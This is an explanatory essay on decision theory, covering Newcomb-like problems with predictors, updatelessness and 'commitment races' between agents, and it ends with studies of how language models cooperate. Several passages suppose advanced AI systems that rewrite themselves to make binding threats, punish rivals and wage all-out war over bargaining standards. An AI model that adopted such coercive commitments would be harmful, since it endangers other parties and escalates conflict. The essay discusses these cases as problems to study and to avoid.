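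Schwarz's point that taking both visible boxes always pays more still applies. The two sides agree about all the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge the agent's act, given the boxes in front of it, or the policy that partly determined which boxes those would be. The agent's speed explains how it could see into the box, but doesn't help settle this disagreement.

### Can an agent hold fixed everything it can't cause?

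Two-boxers rely on the causal reading of the fixity premise, on which an agent holds fixed whatever it can't affect. Philosophers have found a problem with this reading that doesn't depend on computing speed. *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 post by Schwarz, illustrates it with someone deciding whether to raise her arm. She can't affect the past or the laws of nature, so it seems she should hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together already determine whether she raises her arm.

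*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) turns this into a proof using two bets. Let D be the claim that a particular deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature, and suppose you think D is more likely true than false. Let H be the claim that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, if D is true, guarantees you will raise your hand now.

- *Betting on the laws:* you win a prize if you raise your hand and D is true, or if you keep it down and D is false. It seems obvious that you should raise it.
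- *Newcomb on the past:* you get a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if you keep your hand down. You can't affect what happened in 1900, so a causal decision theorist will keep it down, just as she would take both boxes.

Elga proves that a large family of theories can't recommend both choices. The family includes every theory that values an option by its expected payoff on the supposition that you take it, so it covers evidential decision theory and most forms of causal decision theory. Write P(D | raise) for the probability of D on the supposition that you raise your hand, however the theory interprets "supposition". Raising your hand in the first bet requires P(D | raise) to be greater than P(not D | down). Keeping it down in the second, for every M and T, requires P(H | raise) to be no greater than P(H | down). But if you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as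 well, and if you keep it down and H is true, D must be false. Therefore

P(D | raise) ≤ P(H | raise) ≤ P(H | down) ≤ P(not D | down),

which contradicts the requirement for the first bet.

Another of Elga's results concerns the fixity premise directly. Say you are 90% confident of D and try to hold both D and H fixed. If you suppose that you raise your hand, H is at least as likely as D, so its probability is at least 90%. If you suppose that you keep your hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so its probability is at most 10%. H can't have the same probability in both cases, so you can't hold both claims fixed, even though you can't affect either of them.

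Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws in these examples as a predictor, which makes the link to Newcomb's problem clear. D corresponds to the predictor being right, and H to its forecast. In the ordinary problem, a causal theorist can avoid the difficulty by saying that the agent partly controls whether the forecast is right. This is harder to say in the proof-based version of Agent Simulates Predictor, where the forecast is right because set theory doesn't prove false claims about programs. The agent can no more affect this than it can affect the laws of nature. If the agent supposes that it does something else, it must give up either the forecast or the soundness of the proof, and holding fixed whatever it can't cause doesn't determine which.

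Fusco defends causal decision theory by rejecting the assumption in Elga's main proof that you evaluate both bets with the same probabilities. The prizes change what you expect yourself to do, and therefore what you think the predictor foresaw. In one of Fusco's examples, a predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if it expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected you to go there. If you start out 75% confident that you will stay, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. You therefore lean toward staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and so on until you are sure. In another example, you get $20 if the predictor expected you to stay, whatever you do, plus $5 if you go. You go because this adds $5 either way, and you become sure that the predictor foresaw it. You therefore use different probabilities when you choose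 in the two examples, even though you started with the same ones.

Fusco thinks you can likewise raise your hand in the first of Elga's bets and keep it down in the second. If you face both bets at once, you weigh the prize for betting on the laws against T. This seems a good answer to Elga's main proof, but it doesn't affect the result about holding D and H fixed, which concerns a single set of probabilities. It also requires you to be unsure of the forecast while you deliberate, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has already computed the forecast.

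Boris Kment suggests a different solution in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, which is to judge each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect. Kment wants to keep the causal answer in Newcomb's problem while handling cases like Elga's, where the causal answer looks worse. Elga lists this and several other solutions without choosing between them.

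### Deciding before using the forecast

Policy selection, in which an early stage of the agent chooses how the later stage will act, gets the million in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the predictor stops at stage 1,000, and the agent chooses its policy at stage 100. At that stage p isn't settled, so a policy of one-boxing is still correlated with a full box. The predictor has time to compute which policy the agent chooses and respond to it. When the agent reaches stage 1,000,000, it knows p exactly, but it has already decided what to do. If it had chosen its policy at stage 10,000, p would already have been settled, and it would have taken both boxes.

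The agent only has to choose its response without using the forecast, and it can look at the forecast as soon as it has chosen. A slow predictor then needs to follow the agent's reasoning only up to that choice, however much the agent computes afterward.

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) suggests a similar method that uses proofs. The predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent takes both boxes if it proves, within the first M steps of its search, that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. If the proofs are sound, the agent never acts on this rule, because the predictor would then have proved something false. The rule therefore guarantees that the agent won't discover a forecast of one-boxing in its first M steps.

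The agent may still be able to prove in that time that if it one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing. It can then one-box based on this proof without working out the forecast. Wei Dai objected that an agent that checks every proof up to a certain length must eventually find the one that traces the predictor's program and shows its output. Nesov replied that the agent stops long before then. M is tiny compared with the number of steps the agent could take, and deciding early may also keep the agent simple enough for the predictor to understand.

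Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no complete answer, but suggested that an agent might try to keep many kinds of facts unpredictable unless it assumes a particular choice. Gaining control over an event could then just mean being able to predict it only once you suppose what you will do. This is close to the order view, because an agent that computes a fact too soon loses control of it. But the agent loses control because of how it reasons, and could have kept it by deciding sooner. Nesov left open the problem of proving that such an agent and predictor would both settle on one-boxing.

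### Would a learning agent settle on one strategy?

An agent that has to learn how to act in these problems might never settle on either strategy. Suppose it has been taking both boxes and getting $1,000 each time. It is then attracted to the hypothesis that it could get a million by one-boxing, so it tries that for a while, and the predictor starts to fill the box. Once the box is nearly full, the agent notices that taking both boxes would give it another $1,000 on any particular day. It goes back to two-boxing, the box empties, and the cycle can begin again.

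Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove a related result about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They study programs that estimate the value of each action and favor the best. Such a program can settle on a policy only if, given that policy, it takes the best available actions. Reliable two-boxing meets this condition, but reliable one-boxing doesn't if the predictor responds to the agent's policy rather than to each act, because once the box is full, two-boxing would add $1,000. Such a program therefore can't settle on reliable one-boxing, even though that policy would earn it the most.

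The outcome could be better if the predictor learns from the agent's actual choices and the agent cares about its future earnings. Suppose the predictor sets p to the fraction of the last 100 rounds in which the agent one-boxed. Taking both boxes once gains the agent $1,000 immediately, but it lowers p by 0.01 for the next 100 rounds, which costs $10,000 a round, or $1,000,000 in all. A patient agent could learn this from experience and keep one-boxing. An agent that cares only about the current round would still take both boxes, and so would a patient agent that knows it is in its last round.

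A predictor that reads the agent's code and ignores its past choices doesn't provide this kind of feedback. The agent might still learn that it does well when it one-boxes and avoids any calculation too demanding for the predictor to follow. It could also practice on smaller versions of the problem and notice that deciding early tends to work better. But it might not learn this soon enough, because it may already have worked out the forecast by the time it finishes practicing.

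### When extra speed hurts

Suppose again that the predictor stops at stage 1,000, that its box holds p × $1,000,000, and that the inductor's long-run guarantees already hold at the stages involved. Three agents, each choosing by expected payoff given what it has settled so far, would do roughly as follows:

| How far the agent computes | When it chooses its response | What it does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
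| Stage 100 | Stage 100 | One-boxes | About $1,000,000 |
| Stage 1,000,000 | Stage 1,000,000 | Two-boxes | About $1,000 |
| Stage 1,000,000 | Stage 100 | One-boxes | About $1,000,000 |

Extra computing time hurts the agent in the second row because the agent uses it to work out the forecast before deciding how to respond. The agent in the third row has just as much time but neither gains nor loses from it, since its policy is to one-box whatever it computes.

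Extra time helps when the agent uses it to compute something that doesn't respond to its policy, such as a digit of pi that it can bet on. A fast agent can also check whether a supposed predictor actually predicts. If the predictor's code fills the box for everyone, the agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But a slow predictor has to be able to follow this check too. An agent that reads enough of the code to see that the forecast depends on its policy can stop there and one-box. If it keeps reading until it knows the forecast, and only then decides, it will take both boxes.

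## Why rivals race to commit before they learn about each other

Unlike the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor, a rival has a stake in what the agent does, and it may be able to choose what the agent finds when it reads the rival's code. If the agent will treat whatever it finds as fixed and make the best of it, the rival should choose code that makes it best for the agent to do what the rival wants. The agent could do the same to the rival, so each has a reason to commit before it knows much about the other.

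Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this situation a commitment race. The argument is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If someone has maliciously left it with two bad options, it takes the less bad one. The argument then runs:

1. An agent of this kind adapts to any commitment it has learned of.
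2. So whichever agent commits first, in the order in which they learn about each other, shapes what the other does.
3. So each agent wants to commit before it learns more.

Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. They give in to credible threats, and they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. Suppose two of them are dividing $10, and one has bound itself to take $9 or see the money destroyed. The other accepts $1 because it would otherwise get nothing.

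The first step has an exception, because even an agent that looks only at consequences will sometimes resist a threat to protect its reputation. A child who hands her lunch money to a bully, for example, may lose it again tomorrow. Kokotajlo thinks this exception covers most ordinary cases, where the stakes are low. It doesn't apply when a single threat is serious enough, or when nobody who matters will hear how the agent responded.

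The third step doesn't follow from the other two alone, because an agent that thought for longer before committing would usually make better commitments. Kokotajlo grants that agents will weigh this against the advantage of being first, but argues that they will still commit much sooner than would be best for them as a group. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both would gain if they passed many times, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

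### First by whose clock?

Suppose you are due to play Chicken on Friday, and on Monday you throw away your steering wheel. On Tuesday your rival throws hers away without having heard about yours. Committing first didn't help you, because she didn't know about it when she chose. Suppose instead that on Sunday she predicted you would throw your wheel away, and resolved to swerve. Your commitment then influenced her choice, even though you didn't make the commitment until the next day.

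Who commits first therefore depends on what each agent has learned, not on clock time. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and its choice at any point gives way to the commitments it already knows about. In the first case above, each driver committed before learning of the other's commitment, so each was first on her own timeline, and both will crash.

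Game theorists already use "simultaneous" in this way. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that two players choose simultaneously if each chooses without knowing the other's action, even if they choose days apart.

With more than two players, the order of commitment can also determine whether anyone can counter a threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives an example in which one player threatens a second, who obeys. A third player could cancel the threat with a counter-threat, but only by committing before the other two. If the third player commits last, the counter-threat fails because the others know that carrying it out at that point would only leave the third player worse off.

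Players have reason to race to commit only in games where the rival's best reply to a commitment is good for the player who made it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to any rival who finds out. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to cooperate invites the other player to defect, and committing to defect leads to the mutual defection that both were trying to avoid. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes Renou's (2009) general model, in which each player first commits and then acts. Committing to a fixed action can make everyone better off in some games, but no one-sided commitment of this kind produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

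### A race in the game of Chicken

Chicken is such a game. Suppose that if both drivers swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

Before they drive, each can either commit to going straight without looking at what the other has done, or wait and look. A driver who looks and finds that her rival has committed does best to swerve, since 2 is better than 0. If both wait, assume that they see that neither has committed and agree to swerve. Your payoffs are then:

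| | Rival commits | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You commit | 0 | 4 |
| You wait | 2 | 3 |

Let q be the probability that your rival commits. Committing is worth 4(1 − q) to you, and waiting is worth 2q + 3(1 − q). Committing is the better choice when

4(1 − q) > 2q + 3(1 − q),

which is true when q is below 1/3.

If nobody ever committed, q would be zero and you would gain by committing, so mutual waiting is unstable even though it is good for both drivers. An outcome where one driver commits and the other waits would be stable, but they would need a way to settle who commits. If the drivers are alike and have no way to settle it, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to commit one time in three. Both then commit, and crash, one time in nine. Each expects a payoff of 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67, which is less than the 3 each would get from mutual waiting.

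The assumption that two waiting drivers agree to swerve is generous, because each would still rather go straight while the other swerves. Suppose instead that they play Chicken in the ordinary way, with an expected payoff of only 8/3 each. Committing is then better than waiting whenever q is below 2/5. At the new equilibrium, both drivers commit and crash 16% of the time, and both wait and then crash another 4% of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is 2.4.

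The payoffs in the table are those of the original game, with "commit" in place of "go straight". The drivers have more options, but they are still playing Chicken, only at an earlier stage. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about two updateless agents. Each avoids letting its choice depend on what the other demands, because doing so would weaken its bargaining position, so they are back to choosing simultaneously.

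A worse crash makes the race less dangerous if the drivers judge each other correctly. If each driver's payoff from a crash is −97 instead of 0, committing is the better choice only when q, the probability that the other driver commits, is below 1/100. At equilibrium they crash one time in 10,000, and each has an expected payoff of 2.99.

But drivers may misjudge each other. If each thinks the other has a 20% chance of committing, then with the original payoffs, committing seems to be worth 3.2 and waiting 2.8, so both commit and crash. DiGiovanni distinguishes a strategy that is best given what an agent believes when it chooses from one that turns out best. Both drivers chose well in the first sense, so although the crash was a waste, it doesn't show that either of them reasoned badly.

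### Many commitments at once

An agent could make commitments one at a time, as it thought of situations where they would help, or it could become updateless, which Kokotajlo likens to making many commitments at once. The policy an updateless agent chooses today covers every commitment a rival might already have made.

For example, if the agent believes today that its rival has a 20% chance of committing, the policy of going straight whatever it sees is worth 3.2. If it later meets a driver with no steering wheel, it goes straight anyway and crashes, because the risk was worth taking given its earlier beliefs.

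The quality of those earlier beliefs therefore matters a lot. As with policy selection, the agent has to decide how long to think before it commits. A race makes this harder, because every further step of reasoning might reveal what a rival has committed to. Kokotajlo adds that when other agents can follow your thoughts and base their decisions on them, you can't pretend to have committed, so the pressure to commit quickly never goes away.

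As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things could have gone very badly if she had been able to make her threats binding. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and is now glad that making a binding commitment wasn't possible at the time.

### Two standards of fairness

Agents can end up in conflict even when none of them commits to a greedy demand. Kokotajlo gives an example in which two advanced AI systems think briefly about commitment races, and each then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and end up in all-out war.

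The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable accounts of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

They often agree, but not always. Suppose two farms must divide 90 hours of water from a canal, and neither gets any unless they agree on a split. The upstream farm can use all 90 hours, but the downstream farm can use at most 45. Each farm values every hour it can use equally.

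| Standard | Upstream farm | Downstream farm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 45 hours | 45 hours | 45 × 45 = 2,025 is the largest possible product |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60 hours | 30 hours | Each gets two thirds of the most it could use |

If the upstream farm has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and the downstream farm to the Nash standard, they demand 60 and 45 hours, 15 more than the canal can supply. Each farm believes that its own demand is fair and that the other's is 15 hours too high. If each had committed to the other's standard, they would have demanded 45 and 30 hours, leaving 15 unused. The different standards cause a conflict here only because each farm holds the one that favors itself. This may not be a coincidence, since an agent choosing between two reasonable standards has a motive to prefer the one that gives it more.

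DiGiovanni contrasts bargaining problems of this kind with problems like the prisoner's dilemma, where both players would accept mutual cooperation if they could guarantee it. Better tools for making agreements might be enough to solve those. The two farms could have perfect tools and still disagree about which agreement to make.

### The advantage of being easy to read

In Agent Simulates Predictor, a fast agent loses by working out the forecast before deciding what to do. It can lose a commitment race similarly. Suppose your rival in Chicken is a one-line program that always goes straight, and you have time to run it. You see that it will go straight, so you swerve, and you get 2 while it gets 4. The program has no information about you. It gains because its code is simple enough for you to be sure what it will do. If the code were too long for you to follow, you would have to guess, and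 you might go straight.

This advantage shrinks as more agents adopt it. Suppose a share q of drivers are one-line programs and the rest read their rivals' code. When two readers meet, each gets 3. The payoffs are the same as in the commitment table, so the programs do better than the readers until q reaches one third. Beyond that point, the programs meet each other so often that they do worse than the readers.

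A fast agent can always use less computing power, so it can copy the program's trick by handing its steering wheel to a one-line program of its own. This works only if its rival will read that program, and the agent has to hand over the wheel before it finds out what the rival has done. Dai pointed out in a 2009 discussion of these problems that the trick can also fail when two agents reason in similar ways. If one decides to think less, the other may decide the same, and then both hand over their steering wheels and crash.

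A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a dilemma about whether to yield to a program that always goes straight. If rivals expect you to yield, they will turn themselves into that program, so you shouldn't yield. But if you never yield, you are in effect the same program, and when two such programs meet, both get the worst possible outcome.

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that winning this way makes the simpler agent more rational. A piece of cardboard with a move written on it comes first in logical time because it can't respond to anything, but for the same reason it can't adapt to a more complicated problem. Someone also had to decide what to write on it. If they wrote "go straight" because they expected you to read it and swerve, their choice depended on predicting yours, so it is no longer obvious that the cardboard came first.

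### What the race takes from the order view

According to the order view, an agent should treat a rival's commitment as fixed once it learns of it. Kokotajlo's argument relies on this claim and a second one, that the agent does best to yield when the commitment is fixed. An agent gains by committing first only if its rival accepts both claims.

The second claim depends on the payoffs. In the Chicken table, yielding gets you 2 and refusing gets you nothing. But if other drivers were watching and would exploit you later for yielding, you could treat the other driver's commitment as fixed and still do better by going straight, which is how the child with the lunch money reasons.

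The first claim has the same weakness here as it had with slow predictors. A rival that has modeled you may have committed only because it foresaw that you would yield. Its commitment then depends on your policy, even though you learn of it before you choose. A rival that committed without considering you would have done the same whatever your policy was. You can't tell from the missing steering wheel alone which kind of rival you face. Whether you should refuse to yield to the first kind is a separate question.

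### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo addresses the objection that capable agents would never make such foolish commitments, since even a human reader can see the war coming and think of something better. He replies that the race pushes agents to commit early, when they may not yet be very capable and may miss things that people can see. Even agents wiser than people might make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

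Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so there is little reason to expect them among AI systems. Kokotajlo answers that people are restrained in ways that AI systems may not be. A person can't commit for life at will, but an AI system might be able to by altering its code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against. They might also worry less about their reputation, for example if they don't expect to live among other powerful agents who would bully them for showing weakness. Besides, people do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no government to stop them.

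These replies show that some familiar restraints could be missing, but not how often commitments would collide. Easily verified commitments could even make collisions less likely. A collision requires both sides to commit before either learns of the other's commitment, and agents that can read each other quickly have less time to make that mistake.

Kokotajlo also considers the suggestion that any system that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other rushed arguments, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone, but only hopes this is true and wouldn't count on it. The suggestion seems weak because the argument for committing isn't obviously foolish. In the Chicken example, it is correct whenever the rival is unlikely enough to commit.

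DiGiovanni argues that some bad commitments are oversights, as when an agent never thought of another fair way to divide things. Open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent revise its early beliefs when it thinks of a new possibility, could correct those, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make a demand that doesn't depend on your rival's. Even if all capable agents accepted the same decision theory, that wouldn't be enough, because they could still model the problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, since fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents will accept them.

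In a reply to Yudkowsky under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto questions the assumption that smarter agents will find coordination easier. Greater intelligence reliably helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not with beating a copy of yourself, because the copy gets smarter too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like the second task. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share, and it would take a separate argument to show that the first effect is larger.

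*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could easily resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster. In the canal example, the overlap is 15 hours, and the farms stand to lose all 90 hours.

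## How a reasoner should respond to a rival's earlier commitment

Suppose you and a rival are dividing $10, and you learn that it has committed to taking $6 or leaving you both with nothing. If you treat that demand as fixed, you should accept the remaining $4. But if rivals expect you to accept, more of them will make such demands. You could instead refuse, make your own commitment before you look at its commitment, treat the encounter as part of a longer game, or agree in advance on ways to limit the losses if your commitments conflict.

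### Refusing to make greed pay

Yudkowsky would accept a greedy demand just rarely enough that the rival gains nothing by making it. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the rival demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The rival then averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to ask for half. The greedier the demand, the more often he refuses:

| Rival demands | You accept | Rival's average | Your average |
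|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% of the time | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $8 | 62% of the time | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% of the time | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The same method works in Chicken. With the earlier payoffs, if you swerve slightly less than three quarters of the time when you see that your rival has committed, her expected payoff from committing is slightly less than 4 × 3/4 = 3. She would get 3 if you both waited, so she has no reason to commit.

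A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusing a rival's demand punishes its earlier decision to be unfair, not whatever remains after that decision. On this view, you have a reason to refuse even though refusing costs you $4 and the rival can no longer change its mind. Suppose someone turns herself into a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. The rock can't respond to your refusal, but she could have foreseen it while deciding whether to become a rock. Refusing for this reason means rejecting the independence premise.

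Yudkowsky doesn't think a rival can escape his rule by committing earlier, since the rule depends on what the rival demands, not when. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed. He is especially suspicious of arguments that the agent with less computing power will get $9 and the other $1.

But refusal can't deter a rival that committed without ever modeling you. How much this matters depends on how common such rivals are. Suppose a share n of rivals will demand $9 whatever your policy is, and the rest will demand it only if they expect you to accept. If you always accept, you get $1 every time. If you follow Yudkowsky's rule, the second group asks for half, and your average is

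5(1 − n) + 0.55n,

which is more than $1 as long as n is below about 90%. Refusing can therefore be the better policy even when most rivals are immovable. The result is very different if refusal is dangerous. If an immovable rival would also do $100 of damage to you whenever you refused, n would have to be below about 8%.

A rival could try to pass as one of the immovable ones by hiding how it came to make its demand. The commenter on *Commitment Races* thinks this would stop working as it became common. If most rocks with ultimatums had once been unfair people who hid their past, everyone would suspect such rocks and refuse the ultimatums.

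Another commenter, replying to Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, argued that the rivals who never compromise need not be foolish. A rival might commit to this because it expects to lose bargaining power if it ever compromises to avoid conflict. A fair agent commits to refusing for much the same reason. Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, because exploitation must benefit the exploiter, though such an agent might still suffer badly. The commenter agreed, but thought this was trivially true and didn't show that refusing was worth the harm it might bring.

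Soto also asks why a rival should adopt your standard of fairness when it could punish you for not adopting its own. Of the two farms that share 90 hours of canal water, the upstream farm might think it should get 60 hours and the other 30, while the downstream farm thinks each should get 45. If each proposes the split it thinks is fair, Yudkowsky's rule has the downstream farm accept slightly less than three quarters of the time and the upstream farm slightly less than two thirds of the time. The farms waste a lot of water, though less than they would if each always refused the other's offer.

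Dai, who has worked on this problem on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed that he can't resolve a basic problem here, and said he was describing properties that a solution should have. His confidence is therefore a prediction that capable agents will find a solution he hasn't found. Kokotajlo shares some of this optimism but worries about how people will build AI systems. An expert who wanted a theory of rationality would probably adopt a standard one, and the standard ones recommend making the best of whatever the rival has done.

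### Committing before you look

You can't give in to a demand you don't know about, so *Commitment Races* recommends settling your own demand before you simulate your rival. You can take as long as you like to decide, provided you finish before you look at your rival's commitment and before your reasoning becomes too long for your rival to follow.

Since neither side knows what the other will claim, the claims may overlap. Under the post's method for limiting the damage, two sides that have each committed to claim 51% of a pie also commit to two penalties. Each side destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%.

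They start with 50% each, and the first penalty reduces both to 49%. Each is now two points short, so each destroys one more point of the other's share, leaving 48%. This makes the shortfall three points, which leads to more destruction, and so on. The shares settle where

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

which gives x = 47. Each side ends up with 47% of the pie, and they have destroyed 6% between them. The same rules give the following results for other claims:

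| First side claims | Second side claims | First side gets | Second side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 51% | 49% |
| 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| 51% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The second penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, someone who claimed 70% against a rival claiming 50% would still get 50%, and would get the full 70% if the rival turned out to want only 30%. The penalty takes away 20 points when the gamble fails.

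The post's author first worried that you might happen to imagine your rival accurately before you had finished committing. A few days later, the author reported a more serious flaw. Suppose you add an exception to your commitment: you will yield to a rival that became immovable before it could have known about the exception. The exception seems harmless. It saves you from pointless fights with such rivals, and it can't have encouraged them to commit, because they didn't know about it. But if agents generally add this exception, the ones that commit in ignorance do best, and the race may start again.

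The author tentatively suggests that a rival's ignorance may be rarer than it looks. Even if you are too complicated for a simple rival to simulate, you may decide using simpler procedures that it can imagine. Your refusal could then affect how often such rivals make unfair demands. This seems plausible for a rival that has thought at all about how others respond to threats, but not for one that makes the same demand of everyone without thinking.

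Kokotajlo suggests a less drastic version of not looking, meant for an agent that is built on a logical inductor and has to decide how long to think before it commits. The agent would keep reasoning but put off detailed thought about what adversaries might do until it understood commitment races better and had adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties.

In the meantime, the reasoner could study how people have handled similar problems. Kokotajlo mentions cultures in which people who broke their oaths lost a great deal of status, and standards of fairness that have let people with different interests cooperate without inviting exploitation. But it may be hard to learn this history without also learning what a typical rival will demand. A logical inductor also assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about rivals, so it would have to be modified to follow this advice.

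### Treating a rival's shorter thoughts as earlier rounds

Two people who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's previous move. A player who defects loses the other's cooperation in the next round. In *Logical Time*, Demski points out that agents could do something similar in a game they play only once, by treating each other's shorter computations as the earlier rounds.

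Suppose you and your rival each have time to reach stage 1,000 of your reasoning. You work out what your rival would do if it had to stop at stage 500, and copy that choice. At stage 500 you would have copied its choice at stage 250, and so on down to the first stage, where you cooperate. If your rival follows the same rule, you both cooperate at every stage and get 2 each. If your rival always defects, you see this at the earlier stages and defect too, and you get 1 each. Neither of you has to predict the other's final decision, so you don't get stuck in a loop.

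In this scheme, a rival's early commitment is like a move in an earlier round. You hold the move fixed, as the order view recommends, but you also consider how your reply will affect later rounds. If you reward a greedy commitment at stage 500, anyone who examines you at stage 1,000 can see that greedy commitments work on you.

The scheme has a weakness at the last stage. A rival could cooperate at every stage you can examine and then defect at stage 1,000, getting 3 while you get nothing. In an ordinary repeated game, you could punish the defection in the next round, but here there is no next round. Tit-for-tat discourages this defection only if the rival is unsure which stage will count, or expects to face others who have had time to examine what it did at stage 1,000.

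Even without that problem, repeated play permits too many outcomes. According to the folk theorem of game theory, patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, you can guarantee yourself 1 by always defecting, and constant mutual defection is stable. But suppose your rival cooperates in two rounds out of three, defects in the third, and threatens to defect forever if you ever defect. By always cooperating, you average (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33, which is more than 1. Your rival averages (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33. You could make the same threat in reverse, so the two of you still have to settle who gets the better pattern, which is the kind of dispute that started the race.

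Demski refers to a problem that Yoav Shoham and colleagues raised about programs that learn by playing each other. A good player has to learn what the other is doing and also teach the other what will be rewarded, and nobody has a clear account of how to do both at once. More repetition doesn't help, because repeating a repeated game only makes it longer.

The folk theorem has a counterpart for programs that can read each other's code. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) describes a model by Moshe Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each program sees the other's code. If both players submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Many other pairs of programs are also stable, including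 some that give the players very unequal payoffs.

### Forecasting a rival without talking to it

Refusal deters only rivals that can anticipate it, and tit-for-tat works here only if agents can tell what others would do. Some researchers have begun to study whether language models can do this. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) is about agents whose interests partly conflict and who influence each other without communicating or otherwise causally affecting each other.

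According to a comment on experiments of this kind, some recent models tend to reason that agents who think alike will choose alike, which seems to help them avoid defecting against exact copies of themselves. But a model that cooperates because it expects other models to reason as it does may be exploited if they don't, and the comment mentions some evidence that GPT-5 had this weakness. To cooperate safely with a different model, an agent also has to be able to tell whether that model will reciprocate.

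Such choices may be predictable from a small sample. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* describes a method for predicting what a model will do in new scenarios after observing it in 5 to 10 others. The predictions accounted for 51% of the variation in behavior on average, and up to 70%. Models also cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves, so matching choices seem to affect cooperation more than identity does. The researchers could test the models beforehand, so a rival who couldn't would probably make less accurate predictions.

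However, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering.

### Giving commitments time to come back

If two agents have made incompatible commitments, they might avoid a disaster if at least one can still withdraw. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* proposes a system in which every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time. Agents would publish their commitments through a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body, which would record when each one arrived and enforce these rules:

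- Every commitment becomes binding only after the fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it before then.
- Before the delay ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterward. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the maker has a reason to keep it secret.
- A decision can depend on what happens to another commitment only if the other one becomes binding first.

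Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and each learns what the other has done after a one-minute delay. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 10 and the second −20. If both go straight, each gets −100. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game. Bob does the same a second later, before he has heard about Alice's commitment. If these were ordinary binding commitments, they would crash.

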